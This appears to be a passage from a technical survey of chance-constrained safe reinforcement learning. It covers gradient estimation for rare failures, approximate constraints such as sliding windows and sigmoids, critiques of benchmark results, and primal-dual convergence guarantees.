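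A sampler can also learn which conditions are dangerous. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) optimises CVaR, here the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples conditions, selects the episodes with the worst returns and fits the sampling distribution to the conditions in those episodes. As the worst episodes get worse, the distribution gradually moves towards the rare tail. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, so that the sampler can detect if a better policy makes other conditions dangerous.

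Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes would multiply the variance of the gradient estimate by at most $\alpha$. The same calculation applies to the safety gradient with a baseline of 1. If every sampled episode were a failure, each would have a weight equal to the failure probability, and the variance would be at most that probability times its original value. At a failure probability of 0.0001, the variance would fall by a factor of at least 10,000. A real sampler only approximates the tail, so the gain is smaller.

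In their driving test, a car follows an erratic leader that brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so hard braking occurs in about 4% of episodes. The objective covers the worst 1% of episodes, or four in a batch of 400. With the sampler and a schedule that starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst, the agent kept a safer distance and reduced the average cost in the worst 1% by 28% compared with the baselines. The schedule also contributed to performance, since in a maze test the agent found the safe route only when it used both the sampler and the schedule.

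Two features limit the method's usefulness for very rare failures. The programmer has to control the training conditions that account for most of the risk. Greenberg and colleagues also clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If a sampler made a failure 100 times as frequent, the correct weight would be 0.01, and clipping it to 0.2 would exaggerate the failure's contribution twentyfold.

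Recent work applies importance sampling to events caused by an agent's own random choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model produces certain rare outputs. A long chain of choices has to change together to make these outputs more likely, so they search the weights of a second language model for a version that produces them more often. In the settings that were easiest to verify, the estimator was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the same computation, for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$.

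These estimates concern a fixed agent, but a policy gradient method needs a new sampling distribution whenever the policy changes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) trains the behaviour policy itself with policy gradients on a cross-entropy objective, and *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) selects the behaviour policy that minimises the variance of the gradient for ordinary returns. For the safety gradient, such a policy would cause more failures by design, so it should be run only in a simulator and not on a real robot.

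### Reusing earlier gradient estimates

The methods so far estimate each gradient from scratch. But successive policies differ only slightly, and so do their gradients. Recursive variance reduction estimates the change in the gradient and adds it to the previous estimate.

Let $g(\theta,\tau)$ be the gradient estimate from one episode, for example $(G-1)\,S_\tau$. At update $k$, the program draws a small batch of $B$ episodes with the new policy and computes

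$$v_k = v_{k-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[g(\theta_k,\tau_i)-W(\tau_i)\,g(\theta_{k-1},\tau_i)\Big], \qquad W(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\theta_{k-1}}(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(A_t\mid S_t)}.$$

The weight is necessary because the second term estimates the old policy's gradient from episodes of the new policy. The mean of the bracketed expression is the difference between the two policies' gradients. Both terms use the same episode, so most of their noise cancels if the policies are close.

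In the two-step example, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the gradient from −0.0475 to −0.0473. With a baseline of 1, a one-episode estimate of this change has a variance of about 0.0002, compared with 0.045 for an estimate of the gradient itself. But errors in the estimated changes accumulate in the running estimate $v_k$, so the program occasionally replaces it with a new estimate from a large batch. SRVR-PG, introduced in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), does this at regular intervals. It makes one update from a large batch, then a fixed number of updates from small ones (*An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, 2022).

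In theory, the best recursive methods need substantially fewer episodes than REINFORCE to find a policy whose gradient has length at most $\epsilon$. The number of episodes is proportional to $\epsilon^{-3}$ for these methods and $\epsilon^{-4}$ for REINFORCE, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many episodes rather than 10,000 times as many. However, Paczolay and colleagues describe the improvements in earlier experiments as modest.

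Most earlier proofs assumed that the importance weights have bounded variance for every pair of policies, which the example of the two normal distributions contradicts. Paczolay and colleagues replace this assumption with a defensive mixture. Their algorithm, DEF-PG, draws some episodes of each small batch from the old policy and the rest from the new one. With equal shares, which minimise their bound, no weight exceeds 2. They prove the $\epsilon^{-3}$ rate without any assumption about the weights, but their proof requires bounded scores, a condition that Gaussian policies generally violate too. The theorem therefore covers suitable policies with discrete actions, but not the Gaussian policy that Chen and colleagues used for navigation. The bound on the mean squared difference between the two gradient estimates also grows with the fifth power of the average episode length.

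Paczolay and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the two rates in a model where the learner sees rewards and scores but not states or actions. A real agent sees its states and actions, so faster methods may exist.

A recursive estimate still needs failures in the sampled episodes, because with a baseline of 1, a safe episode contributes zero to both terms of the bracket. At a failure probability of 0.0001, a batch of 100 episodes contains no failure 99% of the time, and the running estimate then stays the same while the policy changes. Recursive estimates help most when failures are fairly common or importance sampling makes them so. Lu and Yi use a recursive estimate of this kind in their algorithm for chance constraints with a cost budget.

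## Approximate constraints and how they compare in experiments

Baselines, critics and importance sampling reduce the noise in the gradient of the safety probability without changing the constraint. A designer can instead train the agent on a different constraint whose gradient is easier to estimate. This introduces bias, because the best policy under the substitute may be more cautious than necessary, or it may avoid failures other than those the original constraint was meant to prevent.

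### A bonus for every safe step

The simplest substitute, which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, adds a constant bonus $\mu$ to the reward for each safe state. The agent then learns from failed episodes too, because it still collects the bonus for the safe steps.

The bias depends on how the designer sets $\mu$. If the designer raises it until the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the union bound guarantees the joint chance constraint, but the policy may be too cautious. If the designer stops as soon as a share $1-\delta$ of episodes is safe, the excess caution disappears, but an episode with 15 unsafe steps still loses 15 times as much bonus as an episode with one, even though the joint constraint counts each as a single failure.

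Suppose the robot in the room with the chairs has two policies with the same return, brushing and tangling. The brushing policy touches a chair for one step in 20% of episodes. The tangling policy gets stuck among the chairs for 15 steps in 5% of episodes. With $\delta = 0.05$, only the tangling policy meets the joint constraint. But it loses $0.05\times15\,\mu = 0.75\mu$ of bonus on average, while the brushing policy loses only $0.2\mu$, so training favors the brushing policy for every positive $\mu$. Because that policy is safe in only 80% of episodes, a program that adjusts $\mu$ automatically keeps raising $\mu$, but training still favors the same policy.

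Discounting weakens the guarantee from the union bound. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with a per-step cost and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, which worked better in practice than training without one. They prove that a policy within the discounted limit fails with probability at most $\delta\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $\gamma^{-k}$ over the time steps $k = 0,\dots,T$. Their episodes last 10 seconds at 50 decisions per second, so $\kappa$ is about 30. With their $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the failure probability is 3, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the permitted cost by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint much stricter.

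### The sliding-window constraint

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise between the per-step bonus and the exact constraint. They multiply the indicators of the last $N+1$ states and sum these products over the episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\;\prod_{u=t-N}^{t}\mathbb{1}(S_u\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})\right]\ge\xi.$$

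Each product is 1 if all states in its window are safe and 0 otherwise. With $N=0$, every window contains a single state and the sum counts the safe steps. With $N=T$, the only window is the whole episode and the left-hand side is the safety probability.

The threshold $\xi$ that guarantees the joint constraint follows from the union bound, applied to windows instead of steps. Let $E_t$ be the event that all states from time $t-N$ to time $t$ are safe. The episode is safe exactly when all of these events occur. There are $T+1-N$ of them, so

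$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some window is unsafe}) \le \sum_{t=N}^{T}\big(1-\mathbb{P}(E_t)\big) = T+1-N-\sum_{t=N}^{T}\mathbb{P}(E_t).$$

The last sum is the left-hand side of the window constraint. The failure probability is therefore at most $\delta$ if that sum is at least

$$\xi = T+1-N-\delta.$$

For $T=200$, $N=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, an episode has 196 windows and the threshold is 195.95, so the expected number of unsafe windows must be at most 0.05.

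Chen and Paternain argue that a longer window reduces the bias because it brings the constraint closer to the exact one, but increases the variance because each product depends on more steps. With the safe threshold, however, a longer window can make the constraint more conservative. If the only unsafe state in a 200-step episode occurs halfway through, it makes one window unsafe at $N=0$, six at $N=5$, 101 at $N=100$ and one at $N=200$. If all failures were of this kind, the threshold would allow them in 5% of episodes at $N=0$, 0.8% at $N=5$ and 0.05% at $N=100$.

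The algorithm of Chen and Paternain avoids this problem because it never uses the threshold. It trains the policy on the reward plus $\lambda$ times the product for the current window, but it adjusts the multiplier by the safety of the whole episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k-\eta\,\big(G-(1-\delta)\big)\big]_+.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the subscript $+$ means the program replaces negative values with zero. If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the share of safe episodes must average $1-\delta$, regardless of the window's length. The window only determines which kinds of failure the agent learns to avoid first.

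In this role, a longer window does reduce the bias. A failure of $L$ consecutive steps in the middle of an episode makes $L+N$ windows unsafe. With $N=5$, a 15-step failure loses $20\lambda$ and a one-step failure loses $6\lambda$, so the ratio falls from 15 to about 3.3. The brushing policy now loses $0.2\times6\lambda = 1.2\lambda$ on average and the tangling policy loses $0.05\times20\lambda = \lambda$, so training leads to the tangling policy, which is the one that meets the joint constraint. If the tangling policy's failures lasted 20 steps, it would lose $1.25\lambda$ on average, and a six-state window would be slightly too short for training to favor it.

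The window also makes the reward depend on the recent past. A robot that touched a chair two steps ago cannot earn the bonus, even if its current square is safe. To restore the Markov property, the designer would have to add to the state a count of the steps since the last unsafe one. Chen and Paternain describe the states in their experiments as positions and velocities, without such a count, so a critic that takes only the state as input cannot predict the bonus exactly.

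### A smooth function in place of the indicator

A designer with a differentiable model of the dynamics can replace the indicator with a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1 near the boundary of the safe set. This lets the designer use the pathwise method, which gives a gradient of zero for the indicator itself.

The steepness of the function controls the bias and the variance. For the robot 3 metres from a wall, the probability of stopping short of the wall had a derivative of −0.242 with respect to the mean driving distance. If we replace the indicator with the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-(3-X)/\tau})$, where $X$ is the distance driven and $\tau$ sets the width of the transition in metres, the pathwise method gives the following results.

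| Width $\tau$ | Average derivative | Variance of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.178 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | −0.242 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | −0.242 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | −0.242 | 40 |

A width of 1 metre makes the derivative 26% too small. A width of 0.1 metres removes almost all of this error and gives about the same variance as the score method with a baseline of 1. Narrowing the transition further only adds noise, because the few drives that end close to the wall then determine the estimate, and their derivatives grow in proportion to $1/\tau$.

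The program multiplies the smooth values of all the states in an episode, so small errors accumulate. If each of 200 states lies $4.6\tau$ inside the safe set, each sigmoid is 0.99 but the product is only 0.13, even though the episode was safe. To raise the product to 0.99, the agent would have to stay $9.9\tau$ from the boundary in every state. A width that suits a short episode can therefore make an agent far too cautious in a long one.

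Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, use a modified sigmoid:

$$\phi(z,\tau) = \frac{1+b_1\tau}{1+b_2\tau\,e^{-z/\tau}}.$$

Here $z$ is the margin by which the state is safe, and their experiments use $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.45$. They cite a proof that the gradient of the expected product converges to the gradient of the safety probability as $\tau$ approaches 0. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) discusses a function of the same form and warns that no guidelines exist for choosing its parameters.

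Peng and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 in a simulation and to 0.07 for a real robot that had to keep its centre more than 0.9 metres from that of a moving obstacle. The approximation is loose at 0.07. The function approaches 1.07 for safe states, so its product over the 25 steps of a comfortably safe episode is about 5.4, which is too large to be a probability. The function also stays above half its maximum until the robot is about 0.24 metres too close. These errors affect the direction and size of the policy updates, but not the measured safety. Like Chen and Paternain, Peng and colleagues adjust the multiplier based on the observed share of safe episodes.

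In the simulation, a car had to stay more than 2 metres behind another for 40 steps with a probability of 99.9%. The smooth gradient reached this level of safety within about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Smoothing accounts for only part of the speedup, because the smooth gradient also used the equations of motion directly, while PPO first had to learn from samples how actions affect the cost. The real robot avoided the obstacle in five test scenarios, two of them with an aggressive obstacle, but five scenarios are too few to check whether it met its 99% safety requirement.

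The steepness can also change during the optimisation. *Taylor approximation for chance constrained optimization problems governed by partial differential equations* (2020) refines a logistic approximation step by step. For policy gradients, *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017) replaces the indicator functions in the reward with sigmoids and proves that, as suitable smooth rewards approach the original, their optimal policies converge to the true optimum. Neither result determines how steep the function should be after a limited amount of training.

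The designer can keep a guarantee at a fixed steepness by using a function that is never below the violation indicator, which is 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 for a safe one. In a resource-allocation problem, *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) uses a function that equals 1 for every violation and falls to 0 over a margin $\epsilon$ on the safe side of the limit. This function overstates the risk, so the resulting policy uses at least as much of the resource as necessary. In an example from *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a sigmoid bound overstates the violation rate by a factor of 1.85, and a common convex bound based on CVaR overstates it by a factor of 7 because it gives a large weight to a very unlikely but severe violation.

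Mestres and colleagues smooth their per-step cost only inside the safe set, where it falls gradually from 0 at the boundary to $-\delta/(T+1)$ as the distance from the boundary grows. The cost still jumps from 0 to almost 1 when the state leaves the set, but this is not a problem because they estimate the gradient with scores. The slope gives the agent a small incentive to stay away from the boundary, and the union bound still applies because the smoothed cost is never below the original one.

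### Experiments with the exact gradient

Chen and colleagues compared the exact constraint with the per-step constraint in simulations of increasing difficulty. In the navigation task with 20 steps and five obstacles, the reward was minus the squared distance to the goal. They trained the robot for 250,000 episodes in each of five runs. The average return settled near −2 per step with both exact gradients, SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic.

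They then fixed the weight on safety at values from 40 to 250 for the per-step bonus and from 10 to 50 for the exact constraint, and tested each trained policy on 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, policies trained with the exact constraint generally earned higher returns. Results were similar with one obstacle, 100 steps and a simpler policy. Comparing returns at equal safety is the fairest of their tests, because it does not depend on how well an algorithm hits a particular target.

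The simulated moon landing is a standard benchmark called Lunar Lander. Chen and colleagues set a speed limit of 0.9 at every step, for up to 1,000 steps, and required 95% of the episodes to stay within it. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 episodes.

| Training method | Average share of safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Per-step constraint | 89.0% |
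| Exact constraint, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Exact constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-REINFORCE earned about the same return as the runs with the per-step constraint, and SPG-Actor-Critic earned close to the return of the runs with no constraint. The conservatism of the union bound cannot explain why the per-step runs were less safe, although Chen and colleagues attribute the exact constraint's advantage in their experiments to it. Any policy that meets the tightened limit is safe in at least 95% of episodes. The per-step runs were safe in only 89.0%, so they must have used a looser limit or failed to meet their own constraint.

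The last test used PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym collection. Chen and colleagues compared SPG-Actor-Critic with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm for policies without randomness, and with DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a cumulative constraint. They trained ten policies per method and evaluated each policy five times.

| Task and method | Return | Safety (%) |
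|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
| PointGoal1, cumulative | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| PointGoal1, exact | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1, no constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1, cumulative | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1, exact | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

The exact constraint has higher average return and safety in both tasks, but the spreads are wide. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten policies, only the difference in return on CarGoal1, at nearly three standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would produce. Both differences in safety are about one standard error. A mean of 79.88 with a spread of 39.94 would result if eight policies were almost always safe and two never were. The CarGoal1 averages may therefore reflect how often training failed completely more than how safe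 a typical policy was.

The safety percentages are also hard to interpret. With ten policies and five test episodes each, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%, but 94.30% and 99.06% are not. Either each evaluation consisted of several episodes or the figures measure something else, such as the share of safe time steps.

### Experiments with the sliding window

Chen and Paternain, who also worked on the earlier experiments, later reported a less favourable result for the exact constraint. They used six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, each with either a ball or a four-wheeled car. In Run, the agent earns reward for driving down an avenue and must stay within its borders and a speed limit. In Circle, it must drive around a circle without leaving a safe strip. In Reach, it must reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Each episode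 had a horizon of 200 steps, the target safety probability was 0.95, and training lasted 3,000 iterations. The base algorithm was PPO, except in CarReach, where it was TD3, a successor to DDPG.

Each cell of the table gives the return, followed by the share of safe episodes.

| Task | No constraint | Per-step, $N=0$ | Window, $N=5$ | Exact, $N=T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1,335.5 / 0.00 | 373.8 / 0.60 | 379.9 / 0.87 | 3.1 / 0.61 |
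| CarRun | 515.7 / 0.00 | 240.7 / 0.56 | 230.3 / 0.88 | 71.2 / 0.87 |
| BallCircle | 204.0 / 0.17 | 103.3 / 0.63 | 142.9 / 0.84 | 18.1 / 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 86.1 / 0.55 | 54.9 / 0.75 | 63.7 / 0.82 | 26.9 / 0.96 |
| BallReach | 6.3 / 0.32 | 0.9 / 0.66 | 1.5 / 0.80 | −0.7 / 0.76 |
| CarReach | 4.5 / 0.71 | 1.2 / 0.89 | 1.7 / 0.88 | 0.0 / 0.97 |

The exact constraint and the window differ most in BallRun, where the exact constraint gave a return of 3 at a safety of 0.61 and the window gave 380 at 0.87. The window was both safer and more rewarding than the exact constraint in four of the six tasks. It also did better than the per-step constraint on both measures in four tasks. Its return was lower than the per-step constraint's in CarRun and its safety was slightly lower in CarReach, although Chen and Paternain write that it did better on both measures in all six.

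Only two of the 18 constrained results reached the 0.95 target, both with the exact constraint, in CarCircle and CarReach. In CarReach, the agent was safe mainly because it hardly attempted the task. The reward there is progress towards the goal, and the return was 0.01. Results with the window never exceeded 0.88, so at least 12% of episodes failed when the limit was 5%.

These shortfalls also mean that training had not settled, although Chen and Paternain describe the results as converged. Their rule raises the multiplier by $\eta\,(0.95-\text{safety})$ per update on average, so the multiplier was still rising at a safety of 0.87. With more training, the agent might have become safer and earned less reward. The results compare the methods after a fixed amount of training, at different levels of safety, and do not show which constraint would allow the most reward at a safety of 0.95. The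 uncertainties are mostly small, but Chen and Paternain calculated them from the last 100 values of a running average. They measure how steady the end of training was, not how much the results would vary between independent runs.

### Why the exact constraint ranks differently

Across both sets of experiments, the exact constraint was safer than the per-step one in all nine benchmark tasks, although only by 0.01 in BallRun. Its return matched or exceeded the per-step return in Lunar Lander and the two Safety Gym tasks, but fell well below it in the six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

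One likely reason is the amount of training, since a reliable gradient estimate takes more episodes when the horizon is longer. The navigation robot trained for 250,000 episodes of 20 steps. The Bullet-Safety-Gym agents trained for 3,000 iterations with episodes ten times as long, and the published pseudocode collects one episode per iteration.

The horizon cannot fully explain this, because the exact constraint also worked in Lunar Lander, where episodes can last 1,000 steps. Without any constraint, the agent was already safe in 84% of episodes in Lunar Lander and about 80% in the two Safety Gym tasks, but in none in BallRun and CarRun. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent first learns to move fast, and by the time the multiplier has grown, nearly every episode may be unsafe. The exact constraint then gives the agent no safety bonus to learn from until an entire episode happens to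 be safe, whereas the window gives it a bonus for every stretch of six safe states. The exact constraint reached its target in two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CarCircle and CarReach, where the unconstrained agent was also safest, at 0.55 and 0.71.

The critics also differ, because SPG-Actor-Critic has a separate safety critic, which estimates a probability that does not depend on the multiplier. In the navigation task, Chen and colleagues also built the distance to the nearest obstacle into this safety critic. In the later experiments, they gave the base algorithm a single reward that combined the task reward and the safety bonus, so its critic had to predict the sum of both, and the correct prediction changed whenever the multiplier did. With the exact constraint, the bonus comes only at the end of the episode and depends on a safety flag that the state does not contain.

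The Bullet-Safety-Gym experiments are the better test of the constraint alone because all constraints used the same base algorithm within each task. In Safety Gym, the exact constraint was used with a new gradient estimator and the cumulative constraint with DDPG-Lagrangian, so part of the difference in results may be due to the algorithm. Neither paper varies the horizon, the initial safety and the critic one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

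### Comparisons by other groups

Mestres and colleagues independently report the same difficulty with the exact constraint. In their humanoid and drone tasks (500 and 1,000 steps per episode), the whole-episode indicator tended to stall learning, "possibly due to its sparse nature", so they trained on their smoothed per-step cost instead. They do not give figures for the runs that stalled, so the size of the effect is unclear.

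Their results also show how much performance under a cumulative constraint depends on the algorithm. In a squatting task with a minimum height, they trained five policies with each method. Their algorithm was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier, and earned a very similar reward. It was also safer than Constrained Policy Optimization and earned more reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their algorithm, but only when they chose the right penalty for the task.

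*SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces another algorithm for strict safety requirements and reports the safety probability on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. Constrained Policy Optimization and some related methods were safer on some of the harder tasks, but their reward was often negative. No method, including SB-TRPO, came close to perfect safety on those tasks. Missed safety targets like those in Bullet-Safety-Gym are therefore not limited to the sliding window or the exact constraint.

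The exact constraint does much better than an approximate one when the problem can be solved without policy gradients. Lu and Yi controlled a battery in a simulated 14-node power network and required that the probability of total line overload exceeding a budget be at most 15%. They estimated the transition probabilities from samples, then searched a set of policies for the best one that met this limit with sufficient confidence. For the approximate constraint, they limited the expected overload to 15% of the budget, which guarantees the original limit by Markov's inequality.

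With 1,500 samples per state and action, the search under the exact constraint returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. The substitute returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000, because the estimated overload was too uncertain to satisfy the stricter limit. The exact constraint therefore needed fewer samples than the substitute, which suggests that the poor results in Bullet-Safety-Gym come from noise in the gradient. However, even with known transition probabilities, the exact constraint earned a return of 4.464, only 0.2% more than the substitute's 4.455.

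## Algorithms that enforce the constraint and what they guarantee

An algorithm needs a rule for how much return to give up for safety at each update, whichever form of the constraint it uses. The most common rule sets the weight on safety based on the failures observed.

### The primal-dual method

A primal-dual method searches for the policy and the multiplier together. Chen and colleagues call their version Safe Primal-Dual. It repeats four steps:

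1. Run an episode with the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the gradient of the return and the gradient of the safety probability from this episode, and add them with weight $\lambda$ on safety.
3. Move the policy parameters a small step in the direction of the sum.
4. Run an episode with the updated policy and adjust the multiplier according to its safety indicator $G$.

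With a step size $\eta_\theta$, the policy update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k+\eta_\theta\big(\hat\nabla V+\lambda_k\hat\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G]\big).$$

The multiplier follows the same rule as in the sliding-window experiments, with its own step size $\eta_\lambda$.

Chen and colleagues used $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta_\lambda = 0.002$ for their navigation robot. A failed episode raises the multiplier by $0.002\times0.95 = 0.0019$, and a safe episode lowers it by $0.002\times0.05 = 0.0001$. One failure therefore offsets 19 safe episodes, and the multiplier stays level on average when one episode in 20 fails. The update does not require an estimate of the failure probability.

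With such small steps, the multiplier takes a long time to grow large enough to change the robot's route. In the room with the chairs, the short route returns 10 and fails in 10% of episodes, while the long route returns 6 and fails in 2%, so the robot takes the short route as long as the multiplier is below 50. On the short route, the multiplier rises by only 0.0001 per episode on average. Starting from zero, it takes about 500,000 episodes to reach 50, and the robot hits a chair in about 50,000 of them. A step size of 0.2 would reduce the 500,000 episodes to 5,000, but each failure would then raise the multiplier by 0.19.

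### The duality gap

The multiplier update is a form of gradient descent on the dual function, which gives the best value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier:

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\theta\; V(\theta)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[G]-(1-\delta)\big).$$

The second term is at least zero for any policy that meets the constraint, so every value of the dual function is an upper bound on $P^\star$, the best return under the constraint. The lowest of these bounds is the function's minimum, $D^\star$, and $D^\star-P^\star$ is the duality gap. In the robot's room with $\delta = 0.05$, the dual function is $6+0.03\lambda+\max(0,\,4-0.08\lambda)$. Its minimum, at $\lambda = 50$, is 7.5, which equals the best return under the constraint, so there is no gap.

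A duality gap can appear when the policy class is too small. Suppose the agent in the two-step example earns 1 for each risky action, must use the same probability $p$ of a risky action at both steps, and may fail in at most 10% of episodes. The constraint $(1-0.1p)^2\ge0.9$ permits $p$ up to about 0.513, for a return of 1.026. The Lagrangian, $2p+\lambda\big((1-0.1p)^2-0.9\big)$, is convex in $p$, so for every multiplier its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The dual function reaches its minimum of 1.053 at the multiplier for which these two endpoints tie. An agent could earn 1.053 by tossing a biased coin before each episode to choose between two careful actions and two risky ones, but no single value of $p$ reproduces that behaviour.

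Chen and colleagues bound the gap for the joint chance constraint:

$$P^\star \le D^\star \le P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The extra term is the same one that limits the loss from the union bound, and the proof again assumes that the policy class can represent any assignment of action probabilities to states. In the robot's room, the bound on the gap is 14.3, although the true gap is zero. If the state includes the safety flag and the time step, the gap is zero provided that the class contains every policy on this enlarged state and at least one of them is safer than required.

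### What the theorems guarantee

Three theorems by Chen and colleagues describe the long-run behaviour of Safe Primal-Dual. They assume that after every change in the multiplier, the algorithm improves the policy until its Lagrangian is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value, instead of taking the small policy step. They also assume $\delta<½$.

Their Theorem 4 concerns the multiplier. Among the first $k$ multipliers, let $\lambda_k^{\text{best}}$ be the one with the lowest dual value, and let $\lambda^\star$ be the optimal multiplier. For a fixed starting value $\lambda_0$,

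$$0\le\mathbb{E}\big[d(\lambda_k^{\text{best}})\big]-D^\star\le\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^\star)^2}{2\eta_\lambda k}+\frac{\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2}{2}+\epsilon.$$

In the robot's room example, starting at zero with a step size of 0.002 gives a first term of $625{,}000/k$ and a second term of 0.0009. Increasing the step size to 0.2 reduces the first term to $6{,}250/k$ but raises the second, which does not shrink as $k$ grows, to 0.09.

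In the long run, the expected return averaged over all iterations is at least $P^\star-\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2/2-\epsilon$ (Theorem 5), and the safety probability averaged in the same way is at least $1-\delta$ (Theorem 6). Theorem 6 requires a policy that is strictly safer than the limit and has a bounded return.

Theorem 6 rests on a simple piece of bookkeeping. Every failure raises the multiplier and every safe episode lowers it, so the multiplier records how many failures the run has had beyond its allowance. Adding up the updates gives

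$$\text{share of safe episodes}\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{\lambda_k-\lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda k}.$$

This inequality holds no matter how the algorithm updates the policy. In the navigation experiment with SPG-REINFORCE, the multiplier rose from 0 to about 20 over 250,000 episodes, so at least about 91% of the episodes that set the multiplier must have been safe. The bound reaches the full $1-\delta$ in the long run only if $\lambda_k/k$ shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues derive this limit from the claim that a sequence with bounded running averages is itself bounded, which is false in general. The theorem still holds, because an inequality in their proof of Theorem 4 implies that the expected multiplier grows no faster than $\sqrt{k}$.

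The ideal policy step is a much more serious limitation. It requires a nearly global optimum of a problem that usually has many local optima, and there is no way to tell when to stop without knowing the best value. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call solving such a problem at every iteration computationally intractable. Chen and colleagues instead update the policy once per multiplier update in all their experiments, so the theorems do not apply to the policies they trained.

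Even with the ideal step, the guarantee covers the average over the iterations, not the last policy. In the robot's room, the multiplier stays near 50, so the ideal step keeps switching between the two routes. In the long run, three-eighths of the policies take the short route. The policies' average return is 7.5 and their average safety probability is 95%, as the theorems guarantee. But a designer who stops training while the robot is using the short route gets a policy that fails in 10% of episodes, twice the permitted share.

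### Convergence of the last policy

Theorists have worked on this problem mainly for cumulative constraints. According to a review in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), early primal-dual policy gradient methods used nested loops and had only asymptotic guarantees, which do not cover the policy after a given number of updates. The later NPG-PD method has a guarantee for the average over iterations. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that using such a guarantee requires storing all the policies and drawing one at random, and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. They prove guarantees for the last policy instead.

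Their method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The bonus makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. At the robot's fork, with a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best probability of taking the short route is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-0.08\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

Without the bonus, $p$ jumps from 1 to 0 at $\lambda = 50$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it falls smoothly from 0.98 at $\lambda = 45$ to 0.02 at $\lambda = 55$, passing the constrained optimum of 3/8 at about $\lambda = 50.6$. With the bonus, the multiplier can therefore settle at a value whose best policy meets the constraint. When Lu and colleagues tested a similar choice between two actions, NPG-PD kept oscillating while their method converged.

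Lu and colleagues count the policy gradient evaluations needed to reduce the errors in return and constraint to $\epsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the count grows like $\epsilon^{-5}$ for an algorithm that makes one policy update per multiplier update, so halving the error takes 32 times as many evaluations. A more accurate first policy improves the rate to $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, and solving the policy problem accurately for every multiplier improves it to $\epsilon^{-2}$. These results are for problems with finitely many states and actions. An extension covers policies that are linear in given features before normalisation, but not neural networks.

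Lu and colleagues consider discounted costs without a final time. To fit the joint chance constraint into this model, the designer has to add the safety flag and the time step to the state and divide the first-exit cost at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps, the largest cost is then about 7.5 times the smallest, which worsens the constants in the bounds. The alternative is an earlier finite-horizon result that Lu and colleagues list, but its rate is $\epsilon^{-10}$.

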